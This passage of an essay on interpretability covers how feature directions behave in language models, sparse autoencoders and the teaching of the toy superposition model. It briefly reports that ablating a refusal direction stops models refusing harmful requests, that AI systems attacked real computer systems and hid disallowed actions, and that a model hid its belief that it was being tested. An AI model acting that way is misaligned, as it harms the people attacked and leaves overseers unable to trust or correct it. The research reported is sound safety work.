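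*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) applies the same reasoning inside attention heads, where a matrix and its inverse can also cancel. This affects a result from Gurnee and colleagues, who found that the curves for character count and line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream and almost 1 inside the attention head. Rewriting the head's weights could change the second figure without changing anything the model does. The dot product that controls the head's attention would stay the same, so their explanation of how the head works is unaffected.

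Yao and colleagues also distinguish the direction used to write a feature from the direction used to read it. If features A and B have the arrows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the probe (0, 1.25) recovers B's value exactly, with no interference from A, but points in a different direction from B's arrow. A researcher would therefore add B's arrow to steer a model and use the probe to monitor it.

The toy model avoids both problems because its weights are tied. The same vector encodes and decodes each feature, so only rotations and reflections of the hidden space leave the network's output unchanged, and these preserve angles. If a student trains separate encoding and decoding matrices, any invertible matrix can transform the encoder's vectors while its inverse corrects the decoder. A pentagon can then become lopsided with exactly the same loss.

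## Whether features keep fixed directions and form a fixed list

After training, each feature in the toy network has the same direction on every input and appears in only one layer. The student also knows from the start that there are five features. A student could easily expect that directions in a language model also keep their meaning wherever they appear, and that the model's features form a list that someone could in principle finish.

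A language model's weights are fixed after training, like a toy model's, but its activations depend on all the earlier text and pass through dozens of layers. A direction that tracks a property in one setting may therefore not track it in another.

### A factuality direction that flips during a conversation

If a model represented true and false statements along one fixed direction, a monitor could track activations along that direction and intervene when the model output a statement it represented as false. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a direction stays the same during a conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, yes/no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then fitted a linear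 classifier to separate factual answers from false ones, using the activations on the answer word.

They scored the direction by subtracting the classifier's score for the false answer to each question from its score for the true answer, then adding up the differences. This margin is negative when the direction ranks false answers above true ones.

After a user announced that it was opposite day and the model gave two reversed answers, the factuality direction ranked false answers to new questions above true ones. A direction for ethics also flipped. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their classifier had found something closer to "the right thing to answer now" than to factuality, so they refitted it on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day questions.

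They then replayed two conversations to the model. In one it discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The refitted direction still worked for general science questions after either conversation, but for questions about the conversation's own topic it inverted. The model's accuracy in answering the questions fell too:

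| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness talk | After chakras talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Gemma had not written either conversation, but the result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science-fiction stories that Gemma had supposedly written on request moved the margin much less. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and small in the 4-billion one, so the problem may grow with model size.

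Othello is a similar case, but there we know what the direction represents. The Othello model records whether a disc is "mine", so a probe for black discs fitted only to positions with black to move would work well there and give inverted answers on white's turns. The direction would still mean "mine" on those turns, and the mistake would be in labelling it "black". Gemma's direction may likewise track what is true according to the character Gemma is playing. That would explain why it follows the two sides of an argument but still works on general facts, since a character who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't cross a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role play as the explanation over a change in what the model believes.

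On this reading, the experiment is stronger evidence against the label than against fixed directions. A lie detector fails in either case, and on the topics where the conversation has gone wrong. However, Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and concepts. They also read the activations after the answer was in the text, so they could not check whether this direction affects what the model says.

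### Steering with one vector

Researchers also use directions to steer models, by adding a fixed vector to the activations. In the toy model, adding αWᵢ to the hidden layer changes the readout of feature i by α‖Wᵢ‖² before the ReLU, whatever the input. In a language model, the added vector affects many later nonlinear layers, which can respond differently in different contexts.

In some of the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues tried, but not all, the same vector pushed the model's answers in opposite directions at different points. Tan, Chanin and colleagues evaluated steering on a large set of concepts in 2024 and found that it did not work well for many of them.

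Other directions have proved robust. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that, in each of 13 open chat models, one direction largely controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that these vectors steered models about as well as vectors trained for the purpose. So a direction can transfer widely, but researchers have to test each one in the settings where they will use it.

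### From layer to layer

A vector that layer 5 adds to the residual stream is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it, which is a reason to expect features to keep their directions. But every layer reads the stream through its own weights, and several studies have found that representations seem to change with depth. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023), for example, uses a separately trained translation for each layer to turn activations into predicted tokens.

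Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined the outputs of single neurons and moved them to other layers, where they kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Anyone who looked only at the inputs that activate it would call it polysemantic, but its output is the same in both cases.

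The two sets of findings may be compatible. Suppose an early layer writes (1, 0) for some property and a later layer adds (0, 1) for it. The property's direction has then turned by 45 degrees, although neither contribution has changed its meaning. A probe fitted at the early layer still detects part of the signal at the later layer, but it is no longer the best probe.

### Feature splitting

Training SAEs of different sizes on the same model gave researchers evidence against the second expectation, that features form a fixed list. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found one unit for base64 text in a small SAE and three in a larger one, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Of the three, one responded mainly to the letters, one to the digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

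An SAE can lower its loss by splitting one feature into several. Suppose the vectors for "dog" come in two variants of length 1, one for each of two breeds, lying 20 degrees either side of a central direction. An SAE with one unit for dogs points it along the centre, which leaves a squared error of at least sin² 20° = 0.12 on every dog. With a second unit, it can give each breed its own direction and reduce that error to zero, while the total activity needed for each dog rises only from 0.94 to 1. With the L1 penalty included, splitting gives a lower loss whenever the penalty's weight λ is below 1 + cos 20° = 1.94. A single central unit would stop firing once λ passed 2 cos 20° = 1.88, so splitting lowers the loss at every λ for which that unit would fire.

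The same calculation applies to divisions finer than breeds. Leo Gao of OpenAI has pointed out that an SAE with unlimited width could give every data point its own unit. It would then reconstruct every data point perfectly with one active unit at a time, but it would explain nothing.

Combinations of properties make the list even longer. If a model describes objects by ten properties with ten possible values each, 100 directions are enough. An SAE that learned one unit per combination, like the "red circle" unit described earlier, would need ten billion units. As Shi and colleagues note, an SAE that splits one of the network's features into several units can still score well on the usual evaluations, so we can't tell from the scores which list is right.

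### Whether there is one correct set of units

Leask and colleagues (2025) found that splitting involves more than a larger SAE dividing a smaller one's units more finely, which would be harmless. When they moved units from larger SAEs into smaller ones, some merely replaced units that were already there, but others improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller SAE had missed something. The units of larger SAEs are also often not basic. When they trained a second SAE on the first one's directions, it often broke a unit down into others. A unit for Einstein, for instance, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

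Changing only the random seed changes the list of features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 units on the same part of Llama 3 8B and the same data, and only about 30% of the units matched across seeds. In the five-feature exercise, by contrast, every run of the SAE learns the same five directions, so it is easy to forget to check whether runs agree.

A feature may also cover only part of the concept it is named after. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Turner, Jermyn and Batson distinguish specificity, how likely a concept is to be present when its feature fires, from sensitivity, how likely the feature is to fire when the concept is present. To measure sensitivity, they had Claude rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to each of four concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to yield enough examples. For the other three concepts, the feature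 didn't fully match its named concept, and some evidence suggested that several features covered a broad topic together. A monitor that watched only the feature with the obvious name would miss part of the topic.

One alternative to learning a list of features is to use the network's own neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition in the image model InceptionV1. He attributes its hard-to-interpret last layer to the architecture and to weak tools. With a better architecture but the same model size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimated that about 90% of the sides had one main function and another 7% had two related ones.

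If Cammarata is right, the cat-and-car neuron was a poor reason to look for superposition. But he presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says his percentages depend on what counts as a single thing. The neuron evidence also concerns layers with a privileged basis, so it doesn't rule out superposition in the residual stream.

Looking at neurons doesn't settle how fine-grained the list should be either. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in larger ones it was replaced by neurons for particular cars. So splitting also happens in the networks themselves as they get larger, not only in SAEs.

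### The argument from dark matter

Even if researchers agreed on how finely to divide features, they might be unable to find most of them. Anthropic trained an SAE that found 13 million features in a version of Claude, but Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's updates that these were only a small fraction of the total. The SAE had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features.

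Olah called these missing features a kind of dark matter. SAEs find the most common features first, and larger SAEs find rarer ones, but a large share of the features may be too rare for any SAE to detect. A hundredfold increase in SAE size would mean 1.3 billion units. For a layer 4,096 units wide, the encoder and decoder together would need about 11 trillion weights, probably far more than the model under study. Olah left open whether a more efficient method could avoid the need for so many weights.

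The estimate assumes that every coffee shop has its own feature. A model could instead represent a shop by combining features, such as "coffee shop", a neighbourhood and part of a name. Thirteen million features form about 84 trillion pairs, so a model could represent a great deal about San Francisco without a separate direction for each detail. Olah's observation is good evidence that Claude represents some things that have no individual feature among the 13 million, but it is weaker evidence that a billion directions remain undiscovered.

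### The strong feature hypothesis

The dark-matter estimate rests on the assumption that all of a model's information is stored as directions. In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, criticized this assumption as part of what he called the strong feature hypothesis. The hypothesis combines two independent claims, that all of a network's computation uses linear directions and that each direction represents something a person can understand on its own. If both are true, a long enough list of features describes the model completely. Smith doubted that many researchers would defend the hypothesis outright, but he thought that any plan to check a model feature by feature relies on it.

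Smith begins with the idea of a simple concept, asking whether "dog" is simple or a compound of breeds. If both "dog" and "greyhound" belong in the catalogue of concepts, the catalogue has no natural stopping point. Smith compares such a catalogue to the Borges character who remembers everything and gives every number its own name, missing the point of a number system.

Some directions may also make sense only inside a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter that corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had such a variable, researchers who interpret features by the texts that activate them most would probably find it meaningless. While studying grammar in small models, Smith saw features that encoded whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most suggested something more specific.

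His main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess program may store the board explicitly without storing the rule for moving a knight, because it could simply behave in a way that respects the rule. Some knowledge has to be tacit, or else every stored rule would need another stored rule for how to apply it. When AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, prefers one move because a long search favoured it, the reason may not be stored anywhere in the system. A bacterium behaves as if it wanted to reproduce without representing that goal. If a model's goals or its deceptiveness were tacit, someone could read the whole catalogue of features and not find them.

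The chess example shows tacit knowledge only in the whole system, not in a set of weights, because AlphaZero's search runs in ordinary code that calls the network repeatedly. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. He also accepts that a decision, once made, probably appears somewhere as a variable, though the reasons for it may not. Finding that variable may be enough for a monitor that only has to catch bad decisions.

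Others questioned whether anyone could test the hypothesis. Current methods might not be able to distinguish a network that uses linear directions too strange for people to interpret from one that doesn't use directions at all. Smith answered that a structure that clearly does a job but can't be described in terms of directions would count against the hypothesis. One reader then asked whether MLP layers, which are nonlinear, were already an example. Defenders can reply that MLP layers take in directions and output directions, and that anything left over is noise. Smith traced this picture to *Toy Models of Superposition* and thought the field had accepted it too readily. The hypothesis does make one prediction that researchers can check: larger and better SAEs should settle on a single set of features. SAEs of different sizes, or trained with different seeds, find different features, which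 counts against this prediction.

Smith, whose own job included finding features, thought there was good evidence that networks represent many interesting things as directions, and that SAEs could turn up examples of worrying behaviour. But he thought they couldn't support a guarantee that depends on having seen everything. He later wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong hypothesis was wrong.

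### The move away from complete lists

Elhage and colleagues had hoped for such a guarantee when they proposed listing every feature. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on the broader aim of explaining everything in a network by breaking it into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now puts more weight on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

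Many of the reasons for the update are practical. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to reach. The update is a decision about where to spend effort, which a team could make even if complete lists were possible in principle. But it means the group that proposed the list no longer treats it as the main route to safety.

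Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. Smith and seven colleagues described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving safety problems directly. The seven included Neel Nanda; Josh Engels, who had studied the circular features; and Callum McDougall, who wrote the exercise guide to the toy model.

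*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool that doesn't use a fixed list of features. It trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. An SAE chooses from a fixed set of units, but this autoencoder can combine words in new ways, so it doesn't need a separate entry for every concept. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and other methods supported the finding.

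Training rewards these descriptions only for allowing an accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require them to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training in all three models studied. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text to monitor its models, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

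## How courses assign the exercise and what students learn from it

Some courses have students build the toy model, some only assign the paper, and others go straight to language models. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) has students build it. ARENA runs four- to five-week bootcamps in London and publishes its exercises free online.

### Building the model at ARENA

ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, described the exercise in his 2024 guide, *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*. It covers the basic model, correlated features, hidden ReLUs, the geometry of larger models and SAEs trained on the toy model. In a bonus part, students replicate another Anthropic paper about networks that switch from storing individual training examples in superposition to storing features. Students fill in missing functions and compare their results with a solutions notebook that shows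 all the expected output.

McDougall explains his design choices in *How ARENA course material gets made*. He began with Anthropic's notebook and, for his first version, deleted a few lines from each block of code for students to restore. Later he made feature dimensionality a separate exercise, because Anthropic's code calculated it inside a plotting function, where a student could easily miss it. He based hints on the places where he got stuck, and he tries to end each section with a satisfying result, ideally a plot.

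Ending on a plot motivates students, but it also leads them to think they have finished once their picture matches the solution. A matching picture is weak evidence even that the code is correct. For example, the C program in *Demonstrating Superposition* drew the expected pentagon even though its training step left out part of the gradient.

The 2024 guide recommends a shorter version for most people, with just the basic model and the SAEs. It adds that people who want to go straight to SAEs on language models can probably skip the toy model. ARENA has since renumbered its material. The toy exercise was 1.3.1 in 2024, but *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) lists it as 1.5.4, next to other small networks trained on simple tasks. SAEs for language models are now a separate set, 1.3.3.

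The website arena-in-12-weeks spreads the ARENA material over twelve weeks and asks students for more explanation. In its *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, students complete the basic model and the SAE part, and read only the introduction to correlated features. They then fill in a table comparing the toy model with two small transformers, one that checks whether brackets balance and one that adds numbers modulo 113. For each network they record the target behaviour, the proposed mechanism, a supporting measurement, an intervention or control, and an "evidence limit", which is what their result doesn't establish.

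The same page requires more than a good-looking plot to show that an SAE has recovered the planted features. Students must match learned directions one-to-one with planted ones, then check on fresh data that each unit fires when its feature is present and does not fire when it is absent. They may report low reconstruction error only as evidence that the SAE can reconstruct its inputs.

### Reading the paper, or starting with real models

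Bau's 2024 class at Northeastern University read the toy model paper alongside the paper by Park, Choe and Veitch on choosing an inner product that makes independent concepts perpendicular. Students got the code for both papers and had to discuss whether the two viewpoints contradict each other.

The pentagon and the perpendicular pairs of concepts conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues can make two overlapping directions perpendicular by changing the inner product, but no inner product makes more than two directions in a plane perpendicular to one another, or more than n directions in n dimensions. So the two conflict only if a model has more concepts that can all vary independently than it has dimensions. Neither the pentagon nor a few perpendicular pairs can show whether a language model has that many.

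By spring 2026, the course at Northeastern University covered the toy model less. *Toy Models of Superposition* is one of three readings for a week on steering, and the syllabus lists no toy model for students to build. Students work in teams that each include a doctoral student from another field. Each team studies how language models encode a concept from that field by building a dataset, training a probe and running causal experiments, with the aim of writing a publishable paper. Carcassi's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* describes a similar project course in Amsterdam, where students present papers in the first week and then work in groups with existing interpretability libraries.

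Sankaran's (2026) notes for a statistics course, *Sparse Autoencoders*, go straight to SAEs, with one small artificial example. Students generate 500 noisy points in a plane from two planted directions and train an SAE with three units, one more than needed. They then explain how they would compare the learned activities with the true ones. Later they train an SAE on GPT-Neo's activations for about 2,500 web articles.

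Neither example requires superposition. The artificial example has two features in two dimensions. The GPT-Neo example gives the SAE 500 units for activations with 768 dimensions, although the notes say that an SAE should have more units than dimensions. The code also averages each article's activations over all its tokens, which mixes features active at different places in the text. Students can still find interesting groups of articles this way, but they never see an SAE separate more features than there are dimensions.

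### Student projects

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, treats the exercise as optional. Its *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability* includes superposition and SAEs among six optional resources, while the core ones cover how to build transformers and begin examining their internals. Some participants in BlueDot's alignment course have chosen the toy model for their four-week projects. Emerson, for example, outlined a way to extend Chen and colleagues' work on how the toy model's arrangements develop.

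Hikaru Tsujimura, another participant, tried to extend the result to images of handwritten digits. *Welcome to my AI safety project* describes a small classifier with 49 hidden neurons and a second network that compresses their activations into two numbers, so that each neuron can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. The arrows for the two most important neurons were at right angles without a sparsity penalty, but the arrows pointed in many directions when a penalty was added. Tsujimura concluded that even simple models trained on raw images exhibit superposition.

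The experiment replaces three parts of the toy model, and each replacement weakens that conclusion. The 49 "features" are neurons, and nobody knows whether each one represents a single property of the images. The sparsity comes from a penalty during training, whereas in the toy model it comes from the data. The overlap appears in the added two-unit layer, where 49 arrows must overlap unless nearly all of them shrink to zero. The classifier itself could store its information without superposition and still produce this picture. Tsujimura acknowledges that the geometry was unclear, and the project runs on an ordinary laptop, so others can check it.

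### Where teaching material overstates the result

Several texts present the toy model's assumptions, or results it shows only under certain conditions, as facts about neural networks in general. An older page of the companion site, arena-in-12-weeks' *Superposition & toy models*, opens with "Models pack more concepts than they have dimensions." It also defines a feature as a "human-meaningful property", a definition Elhage and colleagues rejected.

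*Watching Superposition Emerge in a Toy Model*, a write-up of a 30-line version of the exercise, concludes that no single neuron maps to a single concept. But some neurons in Elhage and colleagues' hidden-ReLU model did represent a single feature. Tsugrii (2025), in the self-study chapter *Toy Models*, says the insights "transfer remarkably well" to models with billions of parameters, but the original paper said it was very unclear what would generalise.

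Other errors are harder to spot. Bau's notes state that Elhage and colleagues argue that entangled features are "inevitable", but in their experiments the entanglement disappears when the data is dense or the output has no ReLU. Sankaran uses "superposition hypothesis" for the idea that a neuron can play several roles, but this can also happen without superposition, when perpendicular features are rotated away from the neurons' axes.

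According to McDougall's guide, most features in real models are anticorrelated because any one input contains only a limited number of them. This limit produces only a weak anticorrelation when there are many features. If every input has exactly k of n features active, chosen at random, the correlation between any two features is −1/(n − 1), whatever k is. For five features this is −0.25, which is enough to matter, but for 10,000 features it is −0.0001. Real features can be much more strongly correlated than that, in either direction, because of what texts are about. Students who accept the guide's reason would expect sharing dimensions to be safer in language models than the argument justifies.

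The claim about anticorrelation could mislead students more than the slogan at the top of the page, because it comes with a plausible reason and no exercise tests it. The slogan is easy to correct a few paragraphs later, and the newer companion page does state the limits.

### What is known about learning

Before and after its summer 2026 programme, ARENA surveyed the 26 people who completed it. Their average rating of their own skill in interpretability rose from 3.7 to about 6.3 out of 10, and their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. For the 29 people in ARENA's January programme, the same two ratings rose from 3.7 to 7.0 and from 4.2 to 8.7.

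These figures provide very little evidence about what students learn from the toy model, because superposition was one of about ten topics in a single week and none of the published ratings concerns it. There was no comparison group, and the ratings measure confidence. In the summer survey, a significant minority said afterwards that they had underestimated themselves at the start, which would make their progress look larger than it was. The difference between the two cohorts is just as hard to interpret, because ARENA added new interpretability material between them and the summer cohort had more academics and fewer software engineers.

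Nine of the 26 summer participants chose interpretability as their favourite part, more than chose any other. But several found the pace too intense, and some said that they and others had got through only about half of the material. If a course assigns the whole toy exercise in such a week, students may not reach the later parts, which include the hidden ReLU and the SAE.

Kaieda, a learner who was working through the basic model and the SAE part in August 2026, reported following the mathematics but getting stuck on array shapes, such as which axis stood for examples and which for features. ARENA's code makes this harder by training several toy networks at once, which adds another axis. According to the companion site, confusing these axes leads students to average over the wrong one. For example, averaging over separately trained networks can hide that they settled into different arrangements.

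*Toy Models of Superposition Simplified by Hand* works through a small case by hand because its author, on first reading the original paper, couldn't picture what the arrows represented or what interference looked like. Kaieda needed clearer code and this author needed worked numbers, so a notebook that gives students only functions to complete may help neither.

One learner asked McDougall how importance would work in a real model, since the SAE exercises set it to 1 for every feature. McDougall answered that it would be the average amount by which a feature reduces the model's prediction error when the feature is present. The learner had already tried something like this, training a multiplier for each activation and treating it as the importance, but it improved accuracy by only 1–2%. The exercise doesn't make every student ask this question, but at least one noticed that an adjustable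 parameter in the toy model has no obvious counterpart in a language model.

Kaieda also planned an article about an SAE that had a reconstruction loss of 0.0000 but was still unreadable, so some learners do discover that an SAE can reconstruct its input without recovering the underlying features. But people who publish write-ups are probably more engaged than most learners, and none of these sources tests what students understand about superposition. Any list of common misconceptions is therefore an inference from course texts and individual cases like Tsujimura's. Northeastern's 2026 course invites students to join a study of its learning outcomes, but it assigns the toy model only as reading, so the study is unlikely to show what students learn from building one.

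### Whether to start with the toy model

The main argument for skipping the exercise is that it takes time. Students who want to study language models need to learn about transformers, probes and causal experiments, and the toy model teaches none of these. Its main lesson may also mislead students who come away expecting pentagons or a fixed list of features. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved effort from explaining whole networks to more immediate safety work, and one ARENA participant asked whether the course should spend less time on interpretability because the industry's priorities had changed.

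The case for keeping the exercise is that students know the right answer. In a language model, an SAE unit that seems to respond to legal language may match something in the model well or capture only part of it, and a beginner can't tell which. In the toy model, a beginner can find out in minutes that an SAE with excellent reconstruction has learned the wrong directions. The exercise also takes little compute, and Kaieda found an ordinary processor fast enough.

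Researchers still use toy models. Olah and colleagues used one in 2025 to study weights that are by-products of overlap between features, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines the same question in a small network trained on text. An advanced student could likewise start with a network with planted features and then study one without them.

The stronger argument is for keeping a short version of the exercise and teaching it after SAEs on language models. A student who has already looked at SAE units in a language model has worked without known answers, and is better placed to notice that the toy model provides them. The companion site's older page taught the toy model in week 7 and SAEs on language models in week 8, while the newer version teaches language-model SAEs in week 4 and the toy model in week 6. No available results show whether the new order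 works better, but it at least lets students treat the toy model as a test of a method they have used. For students who have time for only one of the two, the language model is the better choice, unless they plan to rely on SAEs in their own research.

### Tasks that expose the assumptions

Kaieda worked through ARENA with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Such a tool can easily write the twenty lines of code that the basic model needs, so a working notebook is no longer good evidence that a student understands the model. The student's predictions and explanations are better evidence. *Group Research Project*, a university's guide to reproducing papers, gives 20% of the grade for going beyond the original paper, for instance by finding a counterexample to one of its claims. Students may find such a counterexample in each of the following tasks, which use five features and two hidden units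 unless stated otherwise.

The older companion page tells students to expect a pentagon, which leaves them nothing to predict. In a better test, students predict the result before training the model on data changed in a way they haven't seen. All five features are equally important and each is zero 90% of the time, but a single random draw switches all five on together, with separate strengths. Students who have learned only that sparse data gives a pentagon will predict a pentagon here too.

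When five equally strong features are active together, a pentagon arrangement makes them cancel out completely, so the hidden layer receives nothing. The network should instead point all five arrows to the same side of the origin. Without biases and the ReLU, the best arrangement has a quarter of the loss of storing two features and dropping the other three, because it mainly records how strong the five features are overall. Students should conclude that sparsity helps only when features are rarely active *together*.

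Students can also return to independent features and remove the output ReLU; the browser demonstration *Toy Model of Superposition* has a switch for this. With unequal importances, only the arrows for the two most important features should remain. When the importances are equal, students may still see five arrows, and even a pentagon, because the loss is the same for every arrangement that spreads two dimensions' worth of length evenly over the plane.

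Without a ReLU, the arrows for five features can still form a regular pentagon, which looks like superposition. A student should be able to explain why this arrangement doesn't help. The squared lengths of the arrows add up to 2, so each arrow in the pentagon has a squared length of only 0.4. The loss is 60% of the loss from always guessing the average, the same as if the network stored two features and ignored the other three.

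**Activate two features at once.** The newer companion page includes a short program with a fixed pentagon whose arrows have length 1 and no biases. It compares one active feature with two, and finds a much larger error for two. Students should first predict whether this holds for every pair. With the features labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, the outputs are:

| Active at strength 1 | A | B | C | D | E | Mean squared error |
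|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.038 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.338 |

Two neighbouring features active together cause no more error than one feature alone, while two non-neighbours cause about nine times as much. Non-neighbours don't disturb each other when only one is active, but they largely cancel when both are. So students can't rank pairs by interference without saying which features are active.

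In one exercise, students rotate the hidden space. They train the basic model and write one sentence about what the first hidden unit responds to, then turn all the arrows by 180 degrees. Every hidden value changes sign but every output stays the same, so the sentence is now wrong even though the network behaves identically. In the hidden-ReLU model, the same rotation instead leaves every hidden unit that was active on an input at zero. Students have to explain why a description of a single unit could be useful in the second network but not in the first.

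In one assignment, the instructor plants a circular variable by handing out the four inputs from the earlier circle example without saying where they came from. Students will probably report four features in superposition, stored as two antipodal pairs. The instructor then asks them to look for a pattern in the data. The squares of the four numbers always add up to 1, and a single angle determines all of them. Students must decide how many features the network has and justify their answer.

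In one version of the exercise, one student trains a network and gives another only the pairs of hidden values, without the inputs, weights or feature labels. The second student has to work out how many features there are and where their arrows point.

At a density of 0.05, about 90% of the inputs that aren't empty have exactly one active feature, so the points form clear rays from the origin that are easy to count. At 0.3 only 43% do, and many points fall between the rays and obscure them. In a harder version, the network has dropped a feature. That feature leaves no ray, so the second student can't tell from the hidden values that it existed. Of the six tasks, this is the closest to work on a language model, though with a language model nobody can reveal the answer at the end.

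After these tasks, students can fill in a table like this one for their own runs, starting with the first column:

| Assumed | Shown in the toy model | Needs evidence from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are separate variables, each with a single strength | With sparse inputs and an output ReLU, two dimensions can represent five of them | Whether the model's features are separate, one-dimensional and more numerous than its dimensions |
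| Features switch on independently | Overlap costs little when features are rarely active together | How often the particular features that share directions occur together |
| The experimenter sets each feature's importance | When space is short, the network usually drops the least important features | How much each feature contributes to the model's predictions, and in which contexts |
| The hidden layer adds up one fixed arrow per feature | Training chooses the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them | Whether a feature's direction keeps its meaning across texts and layers |
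| The experimenter knows the planted features and can adjust the SAE to match | An SAE can find the directions without seeing the inputs | Whether the SAE's units correspond to anything that the model uses |
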